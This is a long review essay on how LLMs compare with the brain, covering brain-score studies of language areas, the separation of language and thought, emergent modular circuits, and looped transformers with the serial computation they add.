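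The criticism has limits too. All three sets of recordings are small, and Feghhi and colleagues say that complex features might matter much more in recordings with many hours of data per person. Even in their best analysis of the first experiment, simple features didn't explain all of GPT2-XL's match with the brain recordings.

### Shared prediction or shared knowledge?

If the match between LLMs and the brain's language areas is real, it may be because both learn to predict the next word, as Schrimpf proposed. This idea appealed to supporters of predictive coding, the theory of brain prediction that Rao and colleagues favour.

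In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) tested this with five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They evaluated their regressions on a separate story, which avoids the problem of neighbouring sentences. They compared 97 sets of vectors from language models, translation models and simpler systems. Their first result agrees with Schrimpf. The sets that were better for predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two measures.

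But brain match correlated just as strongly (0.86) with how useful a set of vectors was for reproducing all the others, which has nothing particular to do with prediction. It also correlated at 0.78 with how well the vectors reproduced the internal activity of a program that translates English into German. The reasoning that led to "the brain is predicting words" would also imply that the five English listeners were translating into German, though none of them spoke it fluently.

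A more sensible explanation is that learning to predict words is a good way to discover features of language that are useful for almost everything, and that the brain uses such features too. An LLM could then match the brain without sharing its objective.

The last layer of GPT-2 is the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain holds such predictions, that layer should explain something about the brain that other layers don't. But Antonello and Huth found that the match with the brain peaked 60 to 80 percent of the way through the network and then fell steeply. In the small version of GPT-2, the twelfth and last layer explained nothing that the ninth didn't.

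Defenders of predictive coding can plausibly reply that the brain predicts ideas rather than exact words, or that fMRI is too coarse to reveal its predictions. Antonello and Huth answer that anyone proposing a theory of "conceptual" prediction has to specify what evidence would count against it. They argue that brain scores can't support predictive coding, not that it is false. They make the same point about Goldstein's result. Activity before a word begins will carry some information about the word whenever the brain represents the topic and grammar so far, whether or not it is trying to predict.

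*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The study compared how the brain match changed from layer to layer with how surprisal and intrinsic dimensionality changed. Surprisal is higher for words the model gave a lower probability. Intrinsic dimensionality is roughly how many independent numbers it takes to describe a layer's activity, which shows how much the layer compresses information. Neither measure followed the same pattern across layers as the brain match, so neither prediction nor compression seems to explain the match.

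The context-sensitive vectors did not consistently explain brain activity better than static ones either, although they explained some activity that static ones didn't. This result agrees with Feghhi's and comes from far more people and a different kind of text. Yang and colleagues mainly used BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. They also averaged brain activity over 416 fairly large regions, which could hide finer differences.

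### Training text matters more than design

If the match came only from sentence length and position, it shouldn't matter which language a model had learned. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, found that it matters a great deal. They used the same *Little Prince* recordings and compared LLaMA-2-7B, which learned mostly from English, with Baichuan2-7B, a model of the same size and design that learned largely from Chinese. They also tested models trained on many languages, such as XLM-R. These are the brain scores, as a percentage of the noise ceiling:

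| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (mostly English) | 85 | 50 | 70 |
| Baichuan2-7B (largely Chinese) | 59 | 85 | 54 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 83 | 82 | 81 |

A different laboratory recorded each language, so we shouldn't read much into small differences between columns. But two models of the same design swap ranks between languages. Both were tested on the same recordings in each language, so the cause must be their training text, not the scanners.

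Guo and colleagues also found that scores were lower for languages whose grammar differed more from that of the model's main training language, especially in a frontal area associated with syntax. The study covered only three languages, so this pattern is best treated as a hypothesis.

The reversal is good evidence that the match depends on what a model has learned about a language. It also counts against the view that the match is a sign that transformers compute as the brain does. The two models perform the same kind of computation on every text, yet their scores for a given group of listeners differ by as much as 35 points.

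Parra (2025) defends brain scores in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, and the results support the same reading. Parra compared 19 language models with transformers trained on proteins, which are also sequences but contain no words. Only the language models matched the brain. The match remained when Parra compressed each brain image from about 200,000 measurements to 50, so it isn't a by-product of having so many numbers to fit.

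However, removing information about word position from the language models lowered the correlation by up to 0.4. Parra takes this to mean that the match depends on sentence structure. Feghhi would expect the same drop simply because position by itself predicts some brain activity. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The protein results do suggest that position doesn't fully explain the match, since a transformer trained on proteins also has to keep track of position.

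### What happens when a model loses its resemblance to the brain

Correlations don't show whether resembling the brain helps a language model. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried removing the resemblance. They attached a small predictor of brain activity to each language model, then adjusted the model's weights to make the predictor less accurate while training the model to predict text as well as before. The brain data came from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio show. For comparison, they put other copies of each model through the same procedure with the brain images in scrambled order, so that the images no longer matched the text.

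The team then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 sets of language problems, covering syntax, meaning, reasoning and other skills. The models that no longer matched the brain did worse, most clearly on syntax and meaning. Models that the team instead trained towards the brain data improved.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for language competence. The effect was significant for BERT and a small Llama model. For GPT-2, it fell just short of significance on *Harry Potter* ($p = 0.055$) and was inconsistent on the radio stories, where the procedure had removed less of the alignment.

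I think their conclusion goes too far, even if the effect is real. Word meanings predict brain activity, so removing whatever predicts brain activity will damage the model's representation of word meanings, and the model will then do badly on language tests. Antonello and Huth's German example applies here too. Removing everything that helps to reproduce a translation program's activity would presumably also hurt the model, but that wouldn't show that a language model needs to resemble a translation program. The experiment does show that LLMs use the information they share with the brain, which correlations could not have established.

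### The strictest test, and why it proves less than it seems

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) argues that a good prediction score should never be enough, and requires a model to pass four tests. First, the model must predict brain activity better than a set of tough controls. Second, it must reproduce the pattern of similarities found between one brain and another. Third, removing a particular kind of information from the model must worsen its predictions of the matching brain activity. Fourth, the model must come close to the reliability of the brain data.

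One control is the model's own activity, shifted in time so that it no longer lines up with the words. If the shifted version predicts the brain as well as the original, the match can't depend on what the words were. Jia applied the tests to electrode and MEG recordings. None of the 146 combinations that reached the final decision passed any of the four tests.

Jia checked whether brains could pass the test, since a test that nothing can pass would be useless. In one set of electrode recordings, one run of brain activity reproduced the pattern of another. In a second set, from people listening to a podcast, one person's brain activity failed to reproduce another's, so a language model's failure on those recordings means little.

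A bigger difficulty is that only 35 of the 414 comparisons between a model and a brain showed a positive correlation at all, so in most cases there was no apparent match for the controls to explain away. Other laboratories routinely find positive correlations, so Jia's data processing may have lost the effect. Nearly all the comparisons (378) also came from a single set of MEG recordings. The paper makes a good case for tougher controls, but it isn't much evidence that the match found elsewhere is an illusion.

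### The best case for shared computation

Most of the evidence so far concerns what information language models and the brain's language areas contain. To show that they compute alike, researchers would need to compare the steps each uses to produce that information.

*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* comes closest to showing that language models work like the brain's language areas. It compares the order of layers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 with the timing of electrical activity in Broca's area, a frontal part of the language network, and finds that later layers match later activity. Going through similar stages in a similar order would be a more specific resemblance between a transformer and a brain than sharing a set of word meanings.

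Yang and colleagues found that all the layers of a model predicted much the same brain regions, so depth in the network did not correspond to a hierarchy in the cortex. This doesn't refute the electrode study, because fMRI takes two seconds per image and the brain completes the stages of processing a word in less time than that. The stages could still follow an order in time even if they aren't laid out in that order across the brain.

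Even if a model's layers match brain activity in order, the two might not work the same way. Any system that builds the meaning of a sentence from its words has to represent the words first, so early layers and early brain activity might match for that reason alone. The brain can also reach a later stage by passing activity through the same circuits again, whereas a transformer moves on to a new layer.

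*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that vision researchers already knew the sequence of brain areas that process an image, so they could check whether the layers of an artificial network corresponded to it. Nobody has an equally good account of how the brain processes a sentence. Without one, the paper argues, researchers have no criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

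### What a forecaster can take from this

The evidence still supports the inference that LLMs and the brain's language areas represent much of the same information. A lot of it concerns the meanings of individual words, with a smaller and less certain contribution from context. The evidence doesn't establish that they share a goal or an algorithm, to use Marr's distinction. A printed map and a taxi driver's memory, for example, contain much of the same information about a city but work differently. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in their review of the field in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, and say that claims about mechanism also need evidence from behaviour, timing, interventions and biology.

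The information that language models share with the brain's language areas gives Herd's comparison some support, because it suggests that training on text can produce a fair substitute for part of the knowledge in those areas. It doesn't show whether adding memory and planning would be enough for AGI. It also doesn't count against Byrnes's claim, which is about how the cortex learns. A regression compares a trained model with an adult brain, and two very different ways of learning could produce similar knowledge of English.

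Shared computation would matter much more, and it would weaken Byrnes's argument the most. He holds that the cortex is uniform, so if researchers showed that the language areas work and learn like a transformer, his premise would imply that the rest of the cortex does too. LLMs would then already have the algorithm he thinks they lack. Someone who thinks the cortex consists of specialised parts could accept the same finding and still expect LLMs to fail at everything but language.

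If the match between LLMs and the brain's language areas turned out to be entirely an artefact, forecasts for LLMs should barely change, because what LLMs can already do doesn't depend on whether they resemble a brain. Estimates of when they will run companies also shouldn't depend on a correlation with blood oxygen levels in the brain.

Brain scores also have a poor record as a measure of progress. GPT2-XL scored close to 100 percent by Schrimpf's method on two of the three sets of recordings, but it couldn't write a useful program. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that scores keep rising with size on some recordings, while Parra cites work in which scores level off once a model is about as good at language as a person. A forecaster looking at GPT2-XL's brain score in 2021 would have seen almost no room for improvement, but nearly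 everything that makes people think AGI might be close has happened since that model came out.

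## Does the brain's separation of language and thought limit language models?

Sceptics have turned the resemblance between LLMs and the brain's language areas into an argument against LLMs:

1. In people, language and reasoning depend on different brain networks.
2. LLMs correspond to the language network.
3. So LLMs have language without thought, and AGI will need other modules to do the thinking.

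The claim about people is well supported, at least for adults. The claim about LLMs was a fair description of GPT-2 but fits today's models much less well.

### Reasoning without language

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* contrasts two old views of language. The "cognitive" view is that people do at least some of their thinking in language, while the "communicative" view is that they use it mainly to share thoughts they have already formed. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson defended the communicative view in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), arguing that people can think without language and that fluent speech doesn't guarantee intact thought.

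Much of the evidence comes from people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) note in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* that some people with almost no words left can still play chess, do arithmetic and handle complicated social situations. The opposite happens in semantic dementia, where people can go on speaking but lose general knowledge, such as what colour pumpkins are.

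Logic is a harder case, because a logical argument is built from parts much as a sentence is. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two patients, S.A. and G.S., whose language was so damaged that they couldn't reliably work out who did what in "The diver splashed the dolphin". The patients had to find the rule that changed one list of numbers into another, such as reversing the order. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people do. On a test of completing visual patterns, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

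Two patients is a tiny sample, but one is enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason logically without a working language network. Patients with milder aphasia would be weaker evidence, since they might be reasoning with their remaining language.

Kean and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers while they solved easy and hard deduction problems that used almost the same words. Given "if the box is large, it isn't blue" and "the box is large", most people see at once that it isn't blue. Concluding that the box isn't large from the same rule and "the box is blue" takes more effort. The language network was active in both cases, because the volunteers had to read the sentences, but it was no more active for the harder deduction. Finding a number rule raised its activity slightly compared with applying a known rule, but reading real sentences instead of nonsense words had an effect more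 than four times as large.

The multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task, became more active when volunteers looked for number rules or solved visual puzzles. Harder deductions did not make it more active, which surprised the researchers. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025) reports that a separate set of frontal areas responds to deduction, rule-finding, visual puzzles, multiplication and division.

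There is good evidence that reasoning happens outside the language network, but researchers are still working out how the brain divides it up. In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues listed logic among the functions of the multiple demand network. That classification needed revising within two years, so an AI design that copied it would have become outdated.

Some neuroscientists dispute that the brain separates language from thought. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention critics who think the evidence relies too heavily on fMRI. Others point out that patients with worse aphasia also tend to do worse on tests of other mental abilities. I find Kean and colleagues' reply convincing. They argue that strokes damage neighbouring areas whatever their function, so one patient who reasons well without language is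 more informative than a correlation across many patients.

The bigger gap for drawing conclusions about AI is learning. S.A. and G.S. lost their language as adults, so their cases can't show whether they would have learned to reason without it. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) suggests studying how differences in people's experience of language affect their thinking, including during childhood. Mahowald and colleagues note that children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late. Kean and colleagues say their results don't address how language affects development. But an LLM in training is acquiring concepts, which makes it more like a child than like an adult solving puzzles in a scanner.

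### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two skills that people use together in ordinary conversation. Formal linguistic competence is getting the form of language right, such as knowing that English allows "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world. It draws on four abilities that aren't specific to language: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a changing situation, and understanding other people.

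Distinguishing language from thought helps us avoid assuming that a fluent system must be able to think. It also helps us avoid dismissing an LLM as a model of language because it is bad at arithmetic, since the brain's language areas can't do arithmetic either.

In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that LLMs had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. GPT-4, for instance, could do sums with small numbers but not large ones. They thought that predicting words would lead to formal competence but not necessarily to functional competence. They also expected that models would need separate mechanisms for the two to use language as people do. Engineers might build these mechanisms in ("architectural modularity"), or the mechanisms might form during training ("emergent modularity").

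They did not accept the sceptics' conclusion. They wrote that models trained on language could acquire functional competence, since text contains so much of what people know.

Their doubts about word prediction have held up fairly well, since reasoning models also needed reinforcement learning. However, DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can work on a model that has only learned to predict text.

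The expectation that reasoning would come from combining LLMs with other systems has done worse. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) proposed an ambitious version, in which an LLM translates a question into a small program and a separate system reasons about the probabilities. The paper cited the brain's separation of language and thought in support. Such hybrids can work, and Kean and colleagues cite large gains from having language models translate problems into formal logic for a theorem prover. But much of the later progress came from training a single network to reason in the text it generates. Today's agents do run code and proof checkers, but the LLM writes the code and decides what to do with the result, so it is reasoning with tools rather than only translating problems for a separate reasoning system.

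The prediction of separate mechanisms is hard to get wrong, because "built in or emergent" covers almost every way they could arise. It would fail only if a capable model used the same circuits for everything, which researchers can now check by looking inside models.

### Models outgrow the language network

If an LLM were just an artificial language network, it should keep becoming more like the brain's as it improved. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested this with Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. At 34 stages of training, they compared eight models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, to five sets of brain recordings. They excluded whole topics from the data used to fit each regression, which avoids the main flaw in the early brain scores.

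Over training on about 300 billion tokens of text, the models' match with the brain's language network rose sharply, peaked after about 8 billion tokens, and then levelled off or fell. Grammar scores also levelled off early, at around 4 billion tokens, but scores for world knowledge and reasoning kept rising. Early in training, the words the models predicted poorly were increasingly the ones that slowed human readers down, but this overlap shrank as the models became better than people at predicting text.

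AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly encodes formal structure. The curves alone are weak evidence for that, since any two curves that rise early and then level off will correlate. The point where the curves diverge matters more to the sceptics' argument, because most of the training went into abilities that made the models no more like the language network.

A February 2026 study used a more specific marker. Most people process language mainly in the left hemisphere, but the first LLMs predicted activity in both hemispheres about equally well. As a model trains, its predictions improve more for the left. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, wanted to know which ability appears at the same time. They took ten stages of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and compared them with the averaged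 brain activity of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English. To compare the timing, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the asymmetry and to each test score:

$$y = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\beta(x - x_0)}}$$

Here $x$ is the logarithm of the number of tokens the model has seen, $x_0$ is the point where the jump occurs, and $\beta$ measures how abrupt the jump is.

The asymmetry jumped at around 10 billion tokens, just as the model began to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences and to write well-formed text. Its timing didn't match that of arithmetic, school science, common sense or the ability to spot unbalanced brackets. The ten stages ran from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, each with about 2.5 times as much training text as the one before, so abilities that emerged between two consecutive stages would look simultaneous. A coincidence is much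 less likely, though, because the result also held for two Pythia models and for French and Chinese listeners. OLMo-2 was trained on little French or Chinese, so it learned their grammar later, and the asymmetry also appeared later in those languages.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier warn against concluding that grammar explains the whole match with the brain, since word meanings also matter a great deal. Still, 10 billion tokens is only 0.25% of 4 trillion. A model at that point in training might deserve to be called an artificial language network, but it would clearly not be AGI.

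Foom's *language models resemble more than just language cortex*, a magazine article about AlKhamissi's study, concluded from such findings that commercial AI is "profoundly brain-like". That conclusion is odd, because the resemblance stops growing 3 percent of the way through training. AlKhamissi told the magazine that models are probably still becoming more similar to the brain, but added, "We're not 100% sure about it."

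If language models resemble the brain, the resemblance may be to areas outside the language network. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, made "expert" versions of three LLMs for six fields, including numbers, space and social life, by prompting or further training. They then used recordings from 62 people to test whether each expert predicted activity in the matching brain areas better than the other five did.

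Matching experts ranked above chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12. Making a model an expert in vintage typewriter restoration, or training it on pirate English, had no comparable effect. But the advantage was small. Matching experts ranked an average of 0.55 places above chance, while experts with shuffled labels ranked 0.31 places above chance when the team tuned their settings in the same way. So LLMs probably contain some of the information that the brain handles outside its language areas, but these results don't show whether LLMs process it in the same way.

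### Specialised circuits inside one network

The sceptics' argument is weaker than the name "language model" makes it seem. LLMs learn to predict text, and text contains sums, computer programs, alibis and quarrels. When a person reads "86 + 15 =", brain areas outside the language network can do the addition. A transformer has only one network, so to predict the next token reliably, it has to develop something that adds within that network during training. *Language and Thought* (2025) similarly argues that LLMs show strong reasoning can develop through language alone, though this doesn't mean that people acquire it that way.

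Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for such circuits in six LLMs with 24 to 123 billion weights. Fedorenko, whose laboratory produced much of the evidence on the brain's language network, is one of the authors. They used 46 tasks in four groups: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave every neuron $i$ in the feed-forward layers a score:

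$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

The bracketed term is the difference in the neuron's activity between the two problems. The gradient $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ measures how much a small change in that activity would shift the model toward one answer over the other. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it responds to the change in the problem and affects the answer.

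The team compared the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. Tasks from the same group had an average overlap of 12.9 percent, against 3.0 percent for tasks from different groups. They then disrupted the top neurons for one task, by giving them the activity they would have had on the alternative problem, and measured the damage to other tasks:

| Neurons disrupted | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same group | Drop in accuracy on tasks in other groups |
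|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

After damage to the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly, much as S.A. and G.S. did. After damage to the physical reasoning neurons, they wrote good English but drew the wrong conclusions. GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, had language neurons separate from the rest but no clear division among the kinds of reasoning.

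Han and colleagues suggest that these divisions, which nobody designed, form because using the same neurons for different tasks causes interference, both when the model is running and when it is learning. Neuroscientists have often explained the brain's divisions by its need to save energy, but nothing in an LLM's training rewards it for using fewer neurons.

"Module" may be too strong a word for what the team found, because even similar tasks depend mostly on different neurons (the overlap is 12.9 percent) and the four kinds of neuron are mixed together in the same layers. The match with the brain is also partly an assumption, because many of the 46 tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. The formal reasoning group follows the older view that the multiple demand network handles logic along with arithmetic and code, but Kean's results contradict that view. The grouping might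 still be justified, because the newly reported reasoning network responds to both deduction and multiplication.

Hanna and colleagues had found a less clear separation between formal and functional tasks in five LLMs and ten tasks. They looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that can do a task by themselves. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with each other, so the team found no single "language network". However, when they tried using one task's circuit to do another task, both formal and functional circuits did better on tasks of their own kind. The grouping may have been clearer in Han's study because it used larger models and more tasks, but the two teams also measured different things.

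Some abilities also share circuits. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) disrupted the parts of 20 models that were most active when the models reasoned about what other people believe. The results suggest that models rely to some extent on the same parts to understand implied meanings. People seem to do something similar, since the brain areas they use to reason about other minds also respond to sarcasm and jokes.

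### What a modularity forecast would still predict

The sceptics' conclusion doesn't follow, because a network trained on text can develop its own mechanisms for reasoning. The brain's separation of language and thought is therefore little reason for engineers to build a separate reasoning module. Han and colleagues cite one attempt to give the "experts" inside a model brain-like specialities. It preserved the model's reasoning performance and made the model easier to understand and steer, but a forecaster who thinks models are held back by a lack of modules would have hoped for a large improvement in ability.

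The brain's specialised networks also aren't evidence against Byrnes's view that the cortex uses a uniform learning algorithm, since a single training method gave LLMs different neurons for physics and for people.

A forecaster who takes modularity seriously can still make testable predictions, such as that an ability and its separate circuits should appear together. GPT-2 fits this prediction, but it differs from Han's models in size, age and training. A better test would follow a single model through training, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did for brain scores. If the model became good at physical reasoning long before any specialised neurons appeared, modularity would look like a by-product.

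Progress should also be uneven. If mathematics and social reasoning depend largely on different neurons, a model can become superhuman at proofs without becoming much better at judging whether a business partner is lying. That would partly support Byrnes's view that mathematics is a special case.

Finally, if an LLM's weights stay fixed after training, no circuit it learned in training can store new events in them. The brain's separate hippocampus, which helps store new memories, is therefore a better argument for adding a component to LLMs than its separate language network is.

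## Recurrence: does AI need the brain's feedback loops?

The cortex has feedback connections almost everywhere, both between areas and within them, while a standard transformer has none during a forward pass. Many people who take the brain as a guide concluded that AI would have to become recurrent to match human thought.

For years, the history of AI suggested that it didn't need feedback loops like the brain's, since it improved enormously after developers removed them. Before 2017, the best language models were recurrent, meaning they read one word at a time and carried a summary of the text so far from each word to the next. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), counts the company's early work on scaling up such networks as a precursor to GPT. Transformers then replaced recurrent networks, largely because a network without that word-to-word dependence can process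 a whole training text at once.

In 2026 companies brought recurrence back in a different form by releasing looped transformers, which run some of their layers several times for each token. Journalists reported that OpenAI had used the technique in GPT-6 Astra. The neuroscientists' prediction that AI would need recurrence was right if AI needs these loops to reason well, but much less accurate if the loops mainly save memory.

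### Thirty extra milliseconds

The clearest evidence that feedback matters comes from vision, where researchers can time the stages of processing. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues collected pictures of objects that monkeys and people could identify but feedforward image networks (those without feedback) could not. They recorded from the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They could decode the object's identity from activity there, but about 30 milliseconds later for these pictures than for pictures the networks could handle. Standard feedforward networks predicted this late activity poorly.

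In 2021 Kar and James DiCarlo temporarily silenced part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, which is connected to that area. The late activity then carried less information about the object, and the monkeys made more mistakes on the slow pictures. This is good causal evidence that a loop through another part of the brain helps monkeys recognize objects.

Tim Kietzmann and colleagues found something similar in people in 2019. They used MEG to follow brain activity during the first 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Networks with feedback and sideways connections did clearly better at reproducing how this activity changed than feedforward networks with the same number of weights.

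But another of Kar's results supports the prediction less. Very deep feedforward networks and a fairly shallow recurrent network both predicted the late activity better than the usual feedforward networks did. Extra layers can apparently substitute for some of the extra processing time.

There is a simple mathematical reason for this. Suppose a circuit updates its state by the same rule in every round:

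$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t)$$

After $R$ rounds, a recurrent network has applied its update function $f$ to its starting state $R$ times. A feedforward network made of $R$ stacked copies of $f$ gives the same result. A deep enough feedforward network can therefore compute anything that a recurrent network can compute in a fixed number of rounds.

Ruben van Bergen and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discussed this equivalence in 2020 and argued that recurrence is still worthwhile because it fits a long computation into limited hardware and lets a system spend more time on hard cases than easy ones. Saving hardware matters much more for a brain, which has to fit inside a skull, than for an engineer with plenty of memory chips.

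### Feldman's hundred steps

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman worked out roughly how many steps a quick thought can take. A neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and a person can name a picture in about half a second. That leaves time for

$$\frac{500\ \text{ms}}{5\ \text{ms}} = 100\ \text{steps}$$

one after another. AI programs of the time took millions of steps over comparable tasks, so Feldman concluded that the brain must do an enormous amount in parallel.

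A transformer also computes in a limited number of sequential steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers with two parts each, so a forward pass takes 122 steps. These steps aren't really comparable to the brain's, since one attention step involves far more arithmetic than a neuron could do in 5 milliseconds. Still, by this crude count, a forward pass takes about as many steps as a fast human judgement, so a fixed number of layers isn't an obvious handicap for the things people do at a glance.

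The difference between the brain and a standard transformer shows up when people think for longer. Someone who thinks for a minute has time for 12,000 steps, which the brain performs by reusing the same circuits. No company trains networks with thousands of separate layers, so a transformer gets extra steps by generating text. It runs through its layers again for each new token, using the tokens it has already written as input.

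### Counting steps in a transformer

If a transformer has $L$ layers, one token gets $L$ layers of serial computation. If the model writes $T$ tokens, each new token goes back in at the bottom, so the longest possible chain is

$$\text{serial depth} \le L \times T$$

With 61 layers and 1,000 written tokens, that comes to 61,000 layers, which is a lot of thinking. But every time the chain returns to the bottom of the network, it has to pass through a single token. Picking one item from a vocabulary of $V$ conveys at most $\log_2 V$ bits, and for a vocabulary of 100,000 words

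$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17\ \text{bits}$$

The vector at the top of DeepSeek's network has 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits each, it could hold about 115,000 bits, or almost 7,000 times as much as the token.

The bottleneck is somewhat less severe than this suggests. A model can spread a result over many tokens, as people do when they write down a long number. It also keeps information from its earlier vectors, which its layers can use when processing a new token, so a short word can be enough to indicate which earlier information is relevant. However, a result that first appears in a high layer can reach the lower layers only as text.

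A looped transformer gets around this by sending the whole vector through some of its layers again. In the most common design, a first group of $P$ layers reads the input, a middle group of $M$ layers runs $R$ times, and a last group of $C$ layers turns the result into a prediction. The depth for each token is then

$$P + R \times M + C$$

A network with 8 first layers, 12 middle layers and 8 last layers stores weights for 28 layers. If it runs the middle group eight times, each token gets $8 + 8 \times 12 + 8 = 112$ layers of computation before the model outputs anything.

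Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* takes the term "opaque serial depth" from Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. It is a proxy for how much step-by-step work a model can do without putting it into words. Looping increases this depth. Writing out more reasoning also gives the model more steps, but people can still read them.

### Eight years of looped transformers

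The idea is almost as old as the transformer. In 2018, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which applied the same layer repeatedly and could stop early on easy symbols. For years, most developers preferred to stack more layers with separate weights.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues revived the design at a larger scale in 2025 with Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights. Huginn has only eight layers and loops the middle four. The number of loops varied between training batches and averaged 32, so a typical token passed through 132 layers. After training, the team could run the model for up to 64 loops. Ouro, which followed later that year, runs its entire stack of layers four times.

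Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, sorted most looped language models into these two families and tested which differences between them matter. They trained small models from scratch on the same 336 billion tokens. Looping only the middle layers beat looping all of them, with the largest gain on competition mathematics, where the score rose from 20.8 to 32.8 percent.

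They also trained two ordinary transformers for reference. One had the same 28 stored layers as the looped models but ran them once. The other had 112 separate layers, so it did as much computation as the looped models but had about four times as many weights. The scores show what loops can and can't replace:

| Test | 28 layers, run once | 28 layers, middle 12 run eight times | 112 separate layers | Share of the gap that looping closes |
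|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 94% |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 81% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 57% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 21.3 | 28.7 | 42.1 | 35% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 25% |

Giving the extra layers their own weights made little difference in school mathematics but a large difference in trivia, presumably because facts take up space in the weights and a loop adds none. Huang and colleagues trained each kind of network only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but most of the differences are far bigger.

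The larger models routed each token to selected experts, as DeepSeek-V4 does. With equal computation in training and use, a looped model with 8 billion stored weights came close to the performance of an unlooped one with 32 billion. The looped model did better on two of the ten tests, tied on one and did worse on seven.

The same model used different experts in different loops, so its eight passes through the same layers did not all perform the same operation. When the researchers forced later loops to reuse the first loop's experts, accuracy fell on all six tasks they tried.

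### When more loops make things worse

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that a looped model often can't solve harder problems simply by running for longer. As the number of loops increases, accuracy typically rises to a peak, then falls and sometimes collapses. After eight loops, the accuracy of the 1.4-billion-weight version of Ouro on school mathematics had dropped 20.5 percent from its peak.

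To see why, think of the loop as heading for a fixed point, a state $h^*$ that another round leaves unchanged, so that $f(h^*) = h^*$. If the current state is off by a small error $e_t$, the next error is approximately

$$e_{t+1} \approx J\,e_t$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how strongly each number in the state affects each number in the next one. The error eventually dies away if $J$'s spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. If every round multiplies an error by 0.8, about a tenth of it remains after ten rounds. If every round multiplies it by 1.2, the error has grown sixfold.

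Yang and colleagues studied the problem in tiny networks that learned to add four-digit numbers. When the steps that rescale the vectors were in their usual place, the networks worked for a while, but their states kept growing until the answers were useless. Another placement kept the states bounded but let them settle on unhelpful values. A training method that penalises a large spectral radius and varies the number of loops reduced Ouro's drop to 8.3 percent and also raised its peak.

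Loops also increase the memory and computation needed for training. The usual method keeps the results of every loop in memory to adjust the weights, so memory use grows with the number of loops. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) cites Geiping's report that training a recurrent model can take as much computation as training a standard model ten times larger.

One solution is to calculate the fixed point directly. A standard transformer first proposes an answer, and a smaller recurrent network refines it until it stops changing. The memory needed for training doesn't grow with the number of rounds. A model built this way with 770 million weights outperformed a standard transformer that had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on twice as much text.

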